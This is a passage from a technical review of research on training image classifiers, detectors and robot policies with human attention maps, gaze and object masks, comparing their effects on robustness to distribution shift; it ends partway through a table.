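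Accuracy on the shifted benchmarks rose about as much for the 500 classes outside the fine-tuning set as for the 500 inside it. This suggests that fine-tuning made the model rely less on backgrounds in general, rather than teaching it more about particular objects. But the effect varied a lot from class to class, perhaps because some objects are easier to recognize in context.

Chefer and colleagues also removed the loss terms one at a time from two mid-sized models. The table gives percent accuracy.

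| Fine-tuning loss | ViT-B, ImageNet-A | ViT-B, ObjectNet | DeiT-B, ImageNet-A | DeiT-B, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.0 | 35.1 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| All three terms | 24.1 | 42.2 | 17.2 | 35.9 |
| Without background term | 19.1 | 39.7 | 13.2 | 33.0 |
| Without foreground term | 24.1 | 41.8 | 17.9 | 35.8 |
| Without confidence term | 17.9 | 37.6 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| True label in confidence term | 21.5 | 40.3 | 17.2 | 35.6 |

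The background term mattered most for DeiT-B, which lost almost all of its gain on ImageNet-A without it. ViT-B kept 4.6 of the 7.1 points it had gained on ObjectNet when the term was removed. Dropping the confidence term sharply lowered ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A and cut its standard accuracy to 77.8%. No run in this comparison used the confidence term alone or paired images with the wrong masks, so some of ViT-B's gain may have come from something other than the object's location.

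With the true label instead of the predicted one, ViT-B gained 5.5 points on ImageNet-A without losing any of its 81.7% standard accuracy.

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the method, under the name RobustViT, as a baseline on the same four shifted benchmarks.

### Masks for a million images

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, worked on a much larger scale, building a dataset with more than a million masks covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. To avoid drawing each mask by hand, they took a network trained against adversarial perturbations and, for each class, found the five internal units that best predicted it. Online workers judged whether each unit responded to the object itself or to something that tends to appear with it. The unit's activation then served as a soft mask on hundreds of images, so people had to judge each visual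 pattern only once.

The workers labeled 4,370 of the 5,000 units as core and 630 as spurious. In 15 classes, all five units were spurious. The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another, as mountains are for "volcano" and "alpine ibex". A flame is useful evidence of a matchstick when its brightness hides the stick, even though it is not part of the matchstick.

Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks using two methods to discourage reliance on pixels outside the core mask $c$. One adds random noise to those pixels in some training batches. The other penalizes the gradient of the classification loss at those pixels, $\|(1-c)\odot\nabla_x\ell\|^2$. The table gives percent accuracy on the new dataset's test images, averaged over four runs.

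| Training | Unaltered images | Noise outside the core region | Noise on the core region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4 | 52.0 | 12.1 |
| Noise | 73.7 | 59.2 | 11.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1 | 54.4 | 12.4 |
| Both | 75.0 | 63.9 | 9.0 |

Using both losses raised accuracy under background noise by almost 12 points without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. The gradient penalty alone added 2.4 points, only slightly more than the variation between runs. This fits what Heo and colleagues later found, that the two losses can work best together.

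But the test resembles the training too closely to show robustness to natural shift. Natural shift can replace a meadow with a kitchen, while the test adds random noise to the meadow, and a network can learn to filter out noise while still relying on the scenery beneath it. The results show that masks can reduce one measured form of dependence on the background across all of ImageNet, but they don't show that the networks would do better on ObjectNet.

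Singla and colleagues also tested 42 existing models with the noise method. Relative core sensitivity, which here has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.41 for convolutional models and 0.23 for transformers. Transformers therefore seem to have relied more on an object's surroundings, which may be one reason Chefer and colleagues had so much to correct.

### Fine-tuning on free-viewing maps

The masks in these experiments record what belongs to the object. Knights instead used SALICON maps, which come from free viewing. As in the experiments of Chefer and colleagues, the model was a pretrained ViT-B with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The training loss was

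$$L=\mathrm{MSE}(z,z_0)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R,h)$$

In the first term, $z$ is the summary of the image that the transformer passes to its classifier, and $z_0$ is the same summary from the original model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the model's rollout map $R$ and the human map $h$. Knights trained the self-attention weights, about a third of the total, and froze the rest, including the classifier.

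A shuffled control repeated this training with each image paired with another image's map. The control model received the same amount of human data, with the same bias towards the centre, but its maps contained no information about the images they were paired with. The model trained on the correct maps matched human maps better than both the original model and the control on all five measures, so it had learned something about where people look in particular images.

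The change in attention was modest. In images with both living and inanimate things, people gave the living ones 0.077 more attention per unit of area (on the study's scale), compared with 0.021 for the original model, 0.025 for the control and 0.029 for the trained model. The original model slightly favoured large objects, whereas the trained model slightly favoured small ones, as people do.

Accuracy did not change measurably. Knights reports Bayes factors in favour of equal accuracy of 222 on ImageNet, 243 on ImageNet-C and 89 on ObjectNet. A factor of 222 means the results are 222 times as probable if the two models are equally accurate as if their accuracies differ by some unknown amount. These factors tend to grow with the number of images when the models are about equally accurate, and the ImageNet test used 50,000. A large difference in accuracy is therefore very unlikely, but these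 results can't rule out a tiny one.

Knights presents this as human-like attention without a loss in accuracy, which is fair. But accuracy on ObjectNet did not rise either, so the result is negative as a test of whether such attention improves robustness.

This negative result is rather weak, though, because the loss penalizes any change in the summary $z$. A model that satisfied this term perfectly would give the same answers as the original on images like those in training, whatever its attention map looked like. The procedure was therefore designed to prevent harm, but it probably also prevented much of the possible benefit. The result also shows how much a rollout map can change while the output stays the same, which is a reason not to treat a more human-like map as evidence of a different strategy.

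The ResNet-50 that Knights trained in a similar way lost 11.6 points on ImageNet, but this doesn't show that human-like attention harms a convolutional network, because the network's attention did not become more human-like. Training was supposed to bring its Grad-CAM maps closer to human maps, but the correlation between them fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights suggests that a transformer has separate attention weights to adjust, while in a convolutional network the same weights determine both where a feature counts and what it is. That may be right, but the two experiments also differed in importance map, learning rate and the weight given to the attention term.

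### Predicting gaze as an extra task

Yao, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Teacher-generated spatial-attention labels boost robustness and accuracy of contrastive models*, used SALICON to help train a network from the start. They first trained a small "teacher" network to predict SALICON maps, then used it to predict a human attention map for every ImageNet training image. The teacher started from random weights, so it couldn't pass on information from ImageNet's class labels.

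The main network was a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method that needs no labels. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping, and trains the network to give them similar features while keeping the features of different images apart. Yao and colleagues added a simple output trained to predict the teacher's map from the network's features. They measured the quality of the features by training a linear classifier on them.

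| Training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contrastive | 67.61% |
| Contrastive, with the teacher's maps | 68.23% |
| Contrastive, with the original SALICON maps and images | 66.35% |
| Supervised | 75.91% |
| Supervised, with the teacher's maps | 76.02% |

The teacher's maps improved the contrastive network by 0.6 points and the supervised one by about 0.1, which is within the error. Using the original human maps made the contrastive network worse than using none, possibly because they covered only SALICON's photographs and not ImageNet's.

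Yao and colleagues report that the contrastive network with the teacher's maps consistently outperformed the one without them on ImageNet-C. They acknowledge that their overall gains are not large. Since ImageNet-C only alters existing photographs, this result is not evidence about new scenes.

Agreement with people changed far more than accuracy did. On a separate set of images with eye-tracking data, correlation with human maps was 0.07 for the ordinary contrastive network and 0.48 for the one trained on the teacher's maps. Both figures measure how well a simple output can predict gaze from the features, not which regions the classifier relies on.

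### Why the results differ

| Study | Human or object map | What the extra loss requires | What was trained | Result under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | Object masks | Importance on the object, little elsewhere | Pretrained transformers | About +5 points on ObjectNet, +1 on sketches |
| Singla and colleagues | Masks of core features | Correct answers despite noise elsewhere, small gradients there | ResNet-50 | +12 points under background noise |
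| Knights | Free-viewing maps | Rollout that matches the map, unchanged features | Attention weights of ViT-B | No change on ObjectNet or ImageNet-C |
| Yao and colleagues | Predicted free-viewing maps | Features that predict the map | ResNet-50 | Consistent gain on ImageNet-C |

The closest comparison is on ObjectNet, where the same architecture gained 7.1 points with object masks and nothing with free-viewing maps. One likely reason is that people viewing an image freely may not look at the labelled object. In a photograph labelled "bow tie", someone with no task would probably look mostly at the wearer's face, while a mask would mark the tie. A model trained on that person's gaze would learn to attend to the face, which is neither the labelled object nor strictly background.

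*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gives more direct evidence that gaze depends on the task. On 4,887 scenes, two current models predicted human fixations better when they were given the same task as the people, either searching for an object or viewing freely, than when they were given a different one. Maps from free viewing are therefore a poor guide to what people use when they classify images. The ClickMe maps used in harmonization avoid this problem because players marked the parts most useful for recognizing a named object.

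The signal can't be the whole explanation, since the loss used by Knights would probably have kept accuracy from changing even with perfect object masks. Chefer and colleagues directly penalized importance on the background, using a map that depends on the class, and let the features change. The extra task used by Yao and colleagues doesn't discourage use of the background, because the features can predict where people look while the classifier still relies on background such as grass. None of these experiments trained the same model with the same loss on both kinds of map, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the human data.

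ObjectNet varies the background, so a model that relies less on backgrounds should do better on it. ImageNet-C leaves each object in its usual setting, so the background still predicts the label, and may be even more useful when fog or blur obscures the object. Equal or slightly better accuracy on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has stopped using backgrounds.

Human data other than attention maps can also improve robustness. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) trained models to reproduce the structure of human similarity judgements and reported better accuracy on ImageNet-A.

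### Current vision-language models

The models in these experiments are small by 2026 standards. ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters, while current vision-language models usually have billions. The newer models also train on far more varied images, the only change that Taori and colleagues found to help on several natural shifts.

Scale has not solved the problem of misleading backgrounds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that they are still a particular source of errors in image encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP 2, which many larger systems use to process pictures. CLIP classifies better when given the object's location. *Alpha-CLIP* (2023) takes a mask as an extra input and raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 66.5% to 68.9% for one version of CLIP and from 73.5% to 77.4% for another. But it needs the mask at test time, which attention supervision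 is meant to avoid. In *LAS-CLIP* (2026), another method of this type, training with masks from two automatic tools gave similar results.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to attention supervision in *FVG-PT*. They adapt CLIP to new tasks with few trainable parameters, using automatically generated masks to guide its attention towards the object. They found that when CLIP misclassified an image, its attention was often on the background. They warn that too much focus on the object weakens CLIP's performance on classes it was not adapted to, because backgrounds carry useful general knowledge. Their method therefore bypasses the object-focused component for those classes.

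This seems to conflict with the gains that Chefer and colleagues found on classes outside their fine-tuning set. But their models had already been trained on those classes in the original ImageNet training. CLIP has to recognize a new class from its name and whatever CLIP already associates with that name, which may include the object's usual surroundings.

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test with human gaze. It covers charts, counting and visual search rather than object recognition under distribution shift, but it uses a current model and a shuffled control. The researchers tracked people's eyes over 7,109 trials as they answered questions about images. A large model then wrote step-by-step solutions to the same questions, linking each step to a location in the image and following the recorded gaze more or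 less strictly. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, on these solutions, then applied reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers and used no gaze.

Agreement with gaze, in bits per fixation, measures how much better the model's chosen locations predict human fixations than a uniform guess does. Half of the human data predicts the other half with a score of 1.97.

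| How the solutions used gaze | Accuracy | Agreement | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Agreement after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| A step for every fixation, shuffled | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Selected fixations only | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Fixations as optional hints | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

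Imitating every fixation brought the model's gaze closest to human gaze before reinforcement learning, but left the model over 8 points less accurate than using no gaze. Sarch and colleagues suggest that people look back at things partly because their memory is limited, a constraint the model doesn't share. When the model imitated every fixation, shuffling the gaze between examples removed nearly all its agreement with people but left accuracy the same, so the content of the gaze didn't affect accuracy.

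Optional hints worked better, giving the model a 1.1-point lead over training without gaze, but reinforcement learning erased that lead. Sarch and colleagues did not test shuffled hints, so it is uncertain whether the early lead came from the gaze itself. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with hints still agreed more closely with human gaze, and 84.1% of the locations it cited were on or near the thing it was describing, compared with 79.8% for the model trained without gaze.

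## Studies with recorded gaze and hand-marked regions in applied tasks

SALICON's viewers had no task, which may be one reason their gaze did little to improve object recognition. In most applied studies, researchers record people doing the same task as the model, such as spotting a fake face, reading an X-ray or steering a robot, so the maps should highlight more of the regions that matter for it. Fake detection also has a natural OOD test, because forgers keep producing new kinds of fakes and a detector has to catch kinds that were absent from its training data.

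### Blurring what people ignored

A printed photograph, a patterned contact lens or a glass eye can fool an iris scanner. Boyd, Bowyer and Czajka (2021), in *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning*, showed iris images to 150 people untrained in examining them. Participants classified each image as a normal live eye or one of seven abnormal types, including printouts, artificial eyes, diseased eyes and the eyes of dead people, and then highlighted at least five regions that supported their answer. Boyd and colleagues kept only the markings that came with correct answers, which left 765 images to train on.

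Their method changes the images instead of adding an attention loss. If $\rho$ is the share of annotators who marked a region, the method blurs that region with a Gaussian filter of width

$$\sigma=\sigma_{\max}(1-\rho)^4$$

Boyd and colleagues trained a convolutional network on eight versions of each of 765 images, blurring regions more when fewer annotators had marked them. Regions nobody marked got the full blur, $\sigma_{\max}$, which ranged from 2 to 16 across the versions. Regions marked by half the annotators got a sixteenth of that, and regions everyone marked stayed sharp. For comparison, they trained the same network on the same images with uniform blur at those eight strengths, plus the unblurred originals. They tested both networks on images from a 2020 competition, which other teams had collected. Average error is the mean of the two preceding error rates.

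| Detector | Training images | Fakes accepted | Live irises rejected | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | Its own | 59.10% | 0.46% | 29.78% |
| Uniform blur | 765 | 3.66% | 93.08% | 48.37% |
| Blur guided by people | 765 | 24.14% | 8.61% | 16.37% |
| No blur, large dataset | 93,190 | 21.74% | 0.47% | 11.10% |

Boyd and colleagues emphasize the drop from 29.78% to 16.37%, but this is a comparison between two different systems trained on different data. The comparison with uniform blur is a better test of the markings, and it shows an even larger difference. Part of that difference comes from the competition's fixed cut-off, at which the uniform-blur detector called nearly everything fake. The detector might have been more accurate with a different cut-off.

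Seven further experiments avoid this problem. In each, Boyd and colleagues left one abnormal type out of training, tested on that type, and compared the detectors across all cut-offs. Guided blur did better than uniform blur in all seven. These experiments are also a better test of unseen attacks, because the competition images included only one kind of fake that was missing from training, with 81 examples of it.

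It is unclear how much people's judgement contributed, because Boyd and colleagues did not test keeping randomly chosen regions sharp or using the markings from a different iris. The annotators also recognized only 56.3% of live irises as live, so some of the correct answers whose markings were used were probably guesses.

### CYBORG and unseen face generators

Several of the same researchers then added human markings to the training loss. In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) showed 363 online workers pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic. The workers picked the real or the synthetic face and marked the regions that supported their choice. They were right 69.2% of the time, whereas people who did the same task without marking regions in an earlier study did no better than chance. The markings from correct answers provided maps for 919 real and 902 synthetic faces, and these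 faces made up the whole training set.

The loss for one image is

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\|h-s\|^2-\alpha\log p(y),\qquad s=\sum_k w_k^{(c)}f_k$$

where $h$ is the human map, $p(y)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, and $\alpha=0.5$. The network's importance map $s$ is a class activation map, a simpler relative of Grad-CAM. It adds up the feature maps $f_k$ of the last convolutional layer, each multiplied by its weight $w_k^{(c)}$ in the final decision. Both maps are on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike RRR, this loss constrains the whole map, so it penalizes a network that concentrates on one eye when people also marked the mouth.

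The test set had 100,000 real faces and 100,000 fakes from each of six generators. Boyd and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on seven times as many images from the same sources. The table gives the AUC, averaged over four kinds of network, each trained ten times.

| Generator | Ordinary | Ordinary, 7 times the data | CYBORG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| StyleGAN | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
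| StyleGAN2 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| StyleGAN3 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| StarGANv2 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

CYBORG beat ordinary training on the same images in 21 of the 24 combinations of network and generator. Some of the training fakes came from StyleGAN2, a close relative of StyleGAN2-ADA, although the paper describes all six generators as unseen. The results on ProGAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN3 are therefore better evidence of performance on unseen generators, and CYBORG still gained 0.07 to 0.10 on those. No method could detect StarGANv2.

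Adding data helped only on the two generators that were in the training set or closely related to it, where it slightly beat CYBORG for two of the four networks. It didn't help on the other generators, and it made performance worse on StarGANv2. This is fair evidence that human markings can be worth more than extra images of the same kind. But we can't tell from it whether they are worth more than extra variety, such as fakes from another generator, which might have been a better use of the money.

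Boyd and colleagues also replaced the human maps with outlines of facial regions produced by a segmentation program. These outlines improved detection, but less than the human maps did. Adding the CYBORG loss to an existing detector of synthetic images raised its AUC only from 0.554 to 0.591.

### Concentration without location

CYBORG shifts a network's importance map toward the places people marked. It also makes the map more concentrated, because people mark only part of a face. In *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors*, Piland, Czajka and Sweet (2023) tested whether concentration alone is enough.

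They measured it by entropy. If $s_{ij}$ is the share of importance in cell $(i,j)$ of the map, then

$$H=-\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}\log s_{ij}$$

A map spread evenly over $n$ cells has an entropy of $\log n$, so the maximum for the 7-by-7 maps is $\log 49$, or about 3.89. Ordinary training gave an average entropy of 3.65, equivalent to an even spread over 38 cells. CYBORG lowered the average to 3.30, or 27 cells, and the human maps averaged 3.0, or 20 cells.

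Piland and colleagues then replaced the human-map term in the loss with terms that depend only on entropy. The first pushed the average entropy of the network's maps towards the average for human maps. The second minimized entropy, and the third, a gentler version, minimized its logarithm. They used CYBORG's training and test images and one kind of network, with ten runs per method.

| Training | What the loss takes from people | AUC |
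|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 0.561 |
| CYBORG | The full maps | 0.636 |
| Match human entropy | Average entropy of the maps | 0.710 |
| Minimize log entropy | Nothing | 0.731 |
| Minimize entropy | Nothing | 0.758 |
| CYBORG and log entropy | The full maps | 0.775 |

Concentration alone raised the AUC more than CYBORG did. Matching the human entropy raised it by 0.149, about twice CYBORG's 0.075, without using any information about where people had looked. Minimizing entropy raised it by 0.197 without any human data.

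Adding the human maps to the log-entropy loss improved performance by a further 0.044, so location may still contribute. But the combination was only 0.017 better than minimizing entropy. Its performance also depended noticeably on its loss weights, whereas the other losses were largely insensitive to theirs. Piland and colleagues don't explain how they chose the best weights.

Concentration may have helped because of differences in the training data. The real training faces came from one research collection, while the StyleGAN2 fakes resembled photographs from the internet, as did the real faces in the test set. A network that used the whole picture could learn to separate the two styles of photograph, and would then mistake real test faces for fakes. Making it rely on a few small regions, wherever they were, could reduce its dependence on style. The best runs had an entropy between 2.0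 and 2.5, or roughly 7 to 12 cells, and networks that concentrated much more than that tended to do worse.

These results make it hard to credit CYBORG's gain to human knowledge of faces. They don't prove that the gain comes from concentrating the model's maps, since CYBORG left those maps less concentrated than the entropy losses did. Training on faces paired with human maps from other faces would help to test whether that knowledge matters. Because all the faces are aligned, a borrowed map would still mark the eyes, nose and mouth, but it would contain nothing about the flaws in the face it was paired with.

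### Gaze against hand marking

The best recent evidence for gaze again comes from iris images. In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) used the same 765 images and hand markings as the 2021 blurring study, plus eye-tracking data from experts and non-experts who had judged the images. They trained one kind of network with a CYBORG-style loss, changing only the source of the maps. They left each of the seven attack types out of training in turn, repeating each experiment 12 times.

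The table gives the percentage of unseen fakes that the detector accepted when its cut-off was set to reject 1% of live irises. Lower is better. The last column averages all seven types.

| Source of the maps | Printouts | Artificial eyes | Printouts of contact lenses | All seven types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 55.4 | 98.7 | 23.4 | 77.8 |
| Segmentation masks | 50.2 | 99.6 | 32.6 | 78.9 |
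| Hand markings, entropy matched to gaze | 64.2 | 99.6 | 25.1 | 78.9 |
| Gaze, whole viewing period | 27.7 | 75.1 | 31.6 | 68.9 |
| Gaze, first impression, outliers removed | 19.2 | 63.2 | 39.4 | 67.1 |

All four versions of the gaze maps lowered the average error by 8 to 11 points, while masks and hand markings did not help. Dowling and colleagues had noticed that hand markings were more concentrated than gaze, so they blurred one set of hand markings until its average entropy matched that of the gaze maps. The blurred set did no better than ordinary training, so the difference in concentration doesn't explain the advantage of gaze here.

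They suggest that hand marking loses information. People have to translate what they saw into a deliberate movement, and the instruction to mark five regions may have led some to include unimportant ones and others to leave things out. Gaze might also record attention to subtle textures that people wouldn't think to mark. This is plausible, but the hand markings came only from non-experts, whereas some of the eye-tracked viewers were experts, so part of the difference may be due to expertise.

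The failure of the hand markings is surprising because the same markings clearly helped when Boyd and colleagues used them to blur the images. The comparison is rough, since the studies measured error differently, but the pattern fits the results on Waterbirds, where using a mask to change the images worked better than using it in a penalty.

The size of the gaze effect is uncertain. The best gaze method was significantly better than ordinary training on four attack types and significantly worse on none. But when Dowling and colleagues pooled all seven types, the 95% confidence interval for its error ran from 42% to 93% because the types differ so much. Seven types are too few to predict how the method would do on an eighth. The study also didn't test gaze maps from the wrong images. The detector accepted two thirds of unseen fakes, which is too many for practical use.

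Gaze data was still useful even with larger pretrained models available. Dowling and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features from three general-purpose image encoders (DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2) without adjusting the encoders. The best classifier accepted 76.7% of fakes on average. Some classifiers did far better than the gaze-trained networks on diseased eyes but far worse on printouts.

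### Gaze in image classification

Two studies present gaze as a way to fix shortcut learning, in which models rely on spurious cues, but neither tested its models on a distribution shift.

*Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used radiologists' gaze instead of the expert-drawn lesion outlines common in medical work. One radiologist read 410 mammograms from the INbreast collection, and three had read 1,170 chest X-rays from SIIM-ACR, some of which showed a collapsed lung. The transformer divides each image into 196 patches. Ma and colleagues blanked out all but the 49 patches the radiologists looked at most, then restored the missing ones just before the last layer so that the network didn't lose all context. They also tried keeping a single 7-by-7 block of patches centred on the most-viewed point, and using masks of the same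 size made from the network's own Grad-CAM maps.

| Patches kept | INbreast accuracy | INbreast AUC | SIIM-ACR accuracy | SIIM-ACR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.1% | 0.854 | 81.2% | 0.745 |
| 49 highest by Grad-CAM | 83.1% | 0.897 | 82.4% | 0.642 |
| One block around peak gaze | 79.5% | 0.889 | 84.0% | 0.659 |
| 49 most viewed | 92.8% | 0.942 | 85.6% | 0.741 |

The Grad-CAM masks are a useful control because they show that hiding three quarters of the patches doesn't produce the full gain by itself. But the samples are small. The INbreast test set had about 83 image crops, so the rise from 83.1% to 92.8% is eight more correct answers. On the chest X-rays, the AUC did not improve, and a network that always answered "no collapsed lung" would have had an accuracy of about 77%.

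The way Ma and colleagues prepared the mammograms raises a further doubt. They centred each test image of a tumour on the tumour but cropped the normal images at random. If they masked the test images as they did the training images, the position of the visible patches could have revealed the diagnosis, because a radiologist who sees a tumour will look at it.

Their evidence about shortcuts comes from comparing Grad-CAM maps with and without gaze guidance for all 410 mammograms. They judged that guidance had clearly improved the maps for 264 of them, and thought it had corrected a shortcut in 151 of these. These judgments measure how plausible the maps look, and a network can produce more plausible maps without being any more accurate at a new hospital. The researchers also split each collection at random into training and test images, so any shortcut that worked in training would have worked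 in the test too.

In *Gaze-Guided Learning*, Li, Xue and Su (2025) used far more images. They enlarged all 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and recorded the gaze of 20 people wearing a virtual-reality headset. Participants saw two pictures from different categories, then looked for five seconds at a picture from one of those categories. A network encodes the gaze path, and the classifier combines this encoding with the image's features.

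Accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.2% for a vision transformer and from 71.0% to 81.8% for a ResNet-50. Li and colleagues again used a random split, with no OOD test. They base their argument about shortcuts on examples, such as a network that had learned to associate people with the labels "bus" and "horse" and focused on the passengers or the rider.

A bigger problem is that the gaze path is an input to the classifier. A person who recognizes a horse may move their eyes in a way that reveals the category, and the classifier can use this without getting better at recognizing horses. Li and colleagues didn't test how well the gaze path alone predicts the category, or how the classifier performs when the path comes from another picture. The result is better evidence that eye movements help identify what a person is looking at than that a network learns from gaze to avoid shortcuts. Attention supervision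 doesn't have this problem because it uses human data only in training.

### Gaze in robot control

Many headsets contain an eye tracker, so recording a person's gaze while they control a robot remotely through a headset adds almost no cost. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Prompts*, recorded 1,200 demonstrations this way, 200 for each of six tasks with a two-armed robot. They used the recordings to fine-tune $\pi_0$, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

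Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of using operators' recorded gaze. The first, attention supervision, comes from *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (March 2026) and adds a loss for mismatch between the model's attention and the gaze location. The original version used synthetic gaze, which Zhou and colleagues replaced with their recordings. The second, gaze prompting, is their own method and draws a crosshair on the camera image where the operator was looking. When the robot works alone, nobody is wearing a headset, so a small network predicts the gaze location from recent images and the instruction, and the crosshair goes there.

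The table gives success rates over 50 attempts per task.

| Task | No gaze | Attention loss | Gaze prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls of the named colour | 38% | 60% | 72% |
| Stack cubes in order | 30% | 44% | 52% |
| Clear a table | 16% | 8% | 44% |
| Fold a towel | 42% | 20% | 44% |
| Put a toilet roll on a spindle | 18% | 44% | 72% |
| Catch a rolling ball | 14% | 24% | 52% |
| Average | 26.3% | 33.3% | 56.0% |

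Gaze prompts raised the success rate significantly on every task except the towel task. A single model trained on all six tasks showed a similar gain, from 20.8% to 49.2%. The attention loss helped on four tasks but hurt on the two longest, perhaps because the model can reduce this loss without learning where to look next.

Some of the benefit of prompting remained when Zhou and colleagues removed the crosshair at test time in the bowl task. Success fell from 72% to 58%, still well above 38%. The drop corresponds to seven attempts out of 50, so its exact size is uncertain.

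In the ball task, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the crosshair's location mattered, which few gaze studies do. They fine-tuned a separate model for each kind of cue. The success rate was 14% with no cue, and it was not clearly different with a crosshair in a random place (10%) or on the ball's current position (12%). It was 38% with a crosshair on the ball's predicted position about half a second later, and 52% with predicted human gaze. The benefit therefore depended on where the crosshair was, and a simple calculation of the ball's path gave more than half of the benefit of gaze. The difference between 38% and 52% is within the uncertainty of 50 attempts.

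None of this tests OOD robustness. The objects started in different places on each attempt, but the robot, the tasks and the general appearance of the scene were the same as in training. Zhou and colleagues say their results do not establish generalization to new instructions, new tasks or substantially different visual conditions. A crosshair could well help a robot ignore unfamiliar clutter, but the small network that places it would also be processing unfamiliar images. Zhou and colleagues haven't yet studied when that network makes confident mistakes.

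*Look, Focus, Act* (2025) is closer to the question. It reports that foveation made its policies more robust to background distractors. Foveated policies process the image in fine detail around the gaze point and coarsely elsewhere, so they receive less information about the background. The method is therefore more like masking the image than attention supervision.

### Gaze as a guide to reasoning

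Sarch and colleagues' study of vision-language models also suggests that strict imitation is a poor way to use gaze. Accuracy was higher when the solutions used selected fixations than when they followed every one, and higher still when fixations were optional hints. The order was the same for Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and MiMo-VL-7B.

Sarch and colleagues got the worst results from the most literal version, which combined the raw fixations with transcripts of people thinking aloud as they solved the problems. Training on this data lowered the model's accuracy from 55.5% to 50.2%. Models trained to follow every fixation also kept returning to things they had already examined, which often led to confusion or loops.

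A model trained only on selected fixations can skip some of what people looked at, but its solutions never include a place where nobody looked. This is a limitation because people can also use information from their peripheral vision. Optional hints remove this restriction, which probably explains their 2.5-point advantage.

Before reinforcement learning, the small lead over training without gaze came almost entirely from visual search.

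| Type of question | No gaze | Fixations as optional hints |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Counting | 67.7% | 68.4% |
| Visual search | 49.9% | 52.9% |

This makes sense because the hard part of visual search is knowing where to look. After reinforcement learning, the difference in search shrank to 0.6 points, but the models still worked differently. The model trained with gaze hints explored more of the image before answering and more often broke the problem into parts, while the one trained without them tended to reach an answer quickly and then focus on checking it.

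### Why the viewer's task matters

Unlike people viewing an image freely, people doing a task look for information, usually just before they need it. Sarch and colleagues cite many eye-movement studies on this, including a 1967 finding that different questions about the same picture produce different patterns of fixation. Task-driven gaze can therefore indicate which details matter for the decision and in what order, even when they are inconspicuous.

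In the robot recordings of Zhou and colleagues, operators doing the ball task settled their eyes near the catching point almost a second before their arms began to move. When clearing the table, they looked at the spot where an object would go about 0.9 seconds before they released it. There was often nothing remarkable at that spot yet, so people viewing the scene freely would be unlikely to look there.

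Gaze reflects the viewer's habits and skill as well as the task. The chest X-ray results with a single block of patches may have been poor because radiologists look in several places. No study here trained the same model on both task-driven and free-viewing gaze for the same images. The argument that gaze is useful because of the task is reasonable, but it therefore rests on comparisons between studies that also differ in their models, losses and tests.

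## Control experiments with random or copied attention maps

Attention supervision can make a model more accurate even when the maps contain no useful information. An extra loss limits how closely a network fits its training labels, and this regularization can help if the labels correlate with a misleading pattern. Piland and colleagues, for example, improved a synthetic-face detector more by concentrating its importance maps, without human data, than by training it on human markings. To test whether the maps' content matters, researchers have to train the same model with the same loss on wrong maps.

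If $A$ is OOD accuracy, the gain over ordinary training has two parts:

$$A_{\text{correct}}-A_{\text{ordinary}}=\big(A_{\text{correct}}-A_{\text{wrong}}\big)+\big(A_{\text{wrong}}-A_{\text{ordinary}}\big)$$

The first bracket is the effect of using correct maps instead of wrong ones, and the second is the effect of adding the loss at all. Most studies of attention supervision measure only the sum of the two effects.

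### Gains that survived random maps

The best-known control experiment comes from visual question answering, where a model receives an image and a question about it. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR. HINT penalizes a model when its input gradients rank the regions of an image differently from human attention maps. SCR uses people's written explanations to identify the important regions, and penalizes the model when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does.

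Both methods had done well on VQA-CPv2, a dataset where the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For example, the answer to most "what colour" questions might be "white" in training and "red" at test, so a model that learns to answer "white" without using the image will do well in training but fail on the test set.

Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with inverted maps, which mark the unimportant regions as important, and with random maps. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over five runs.

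| Maps | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
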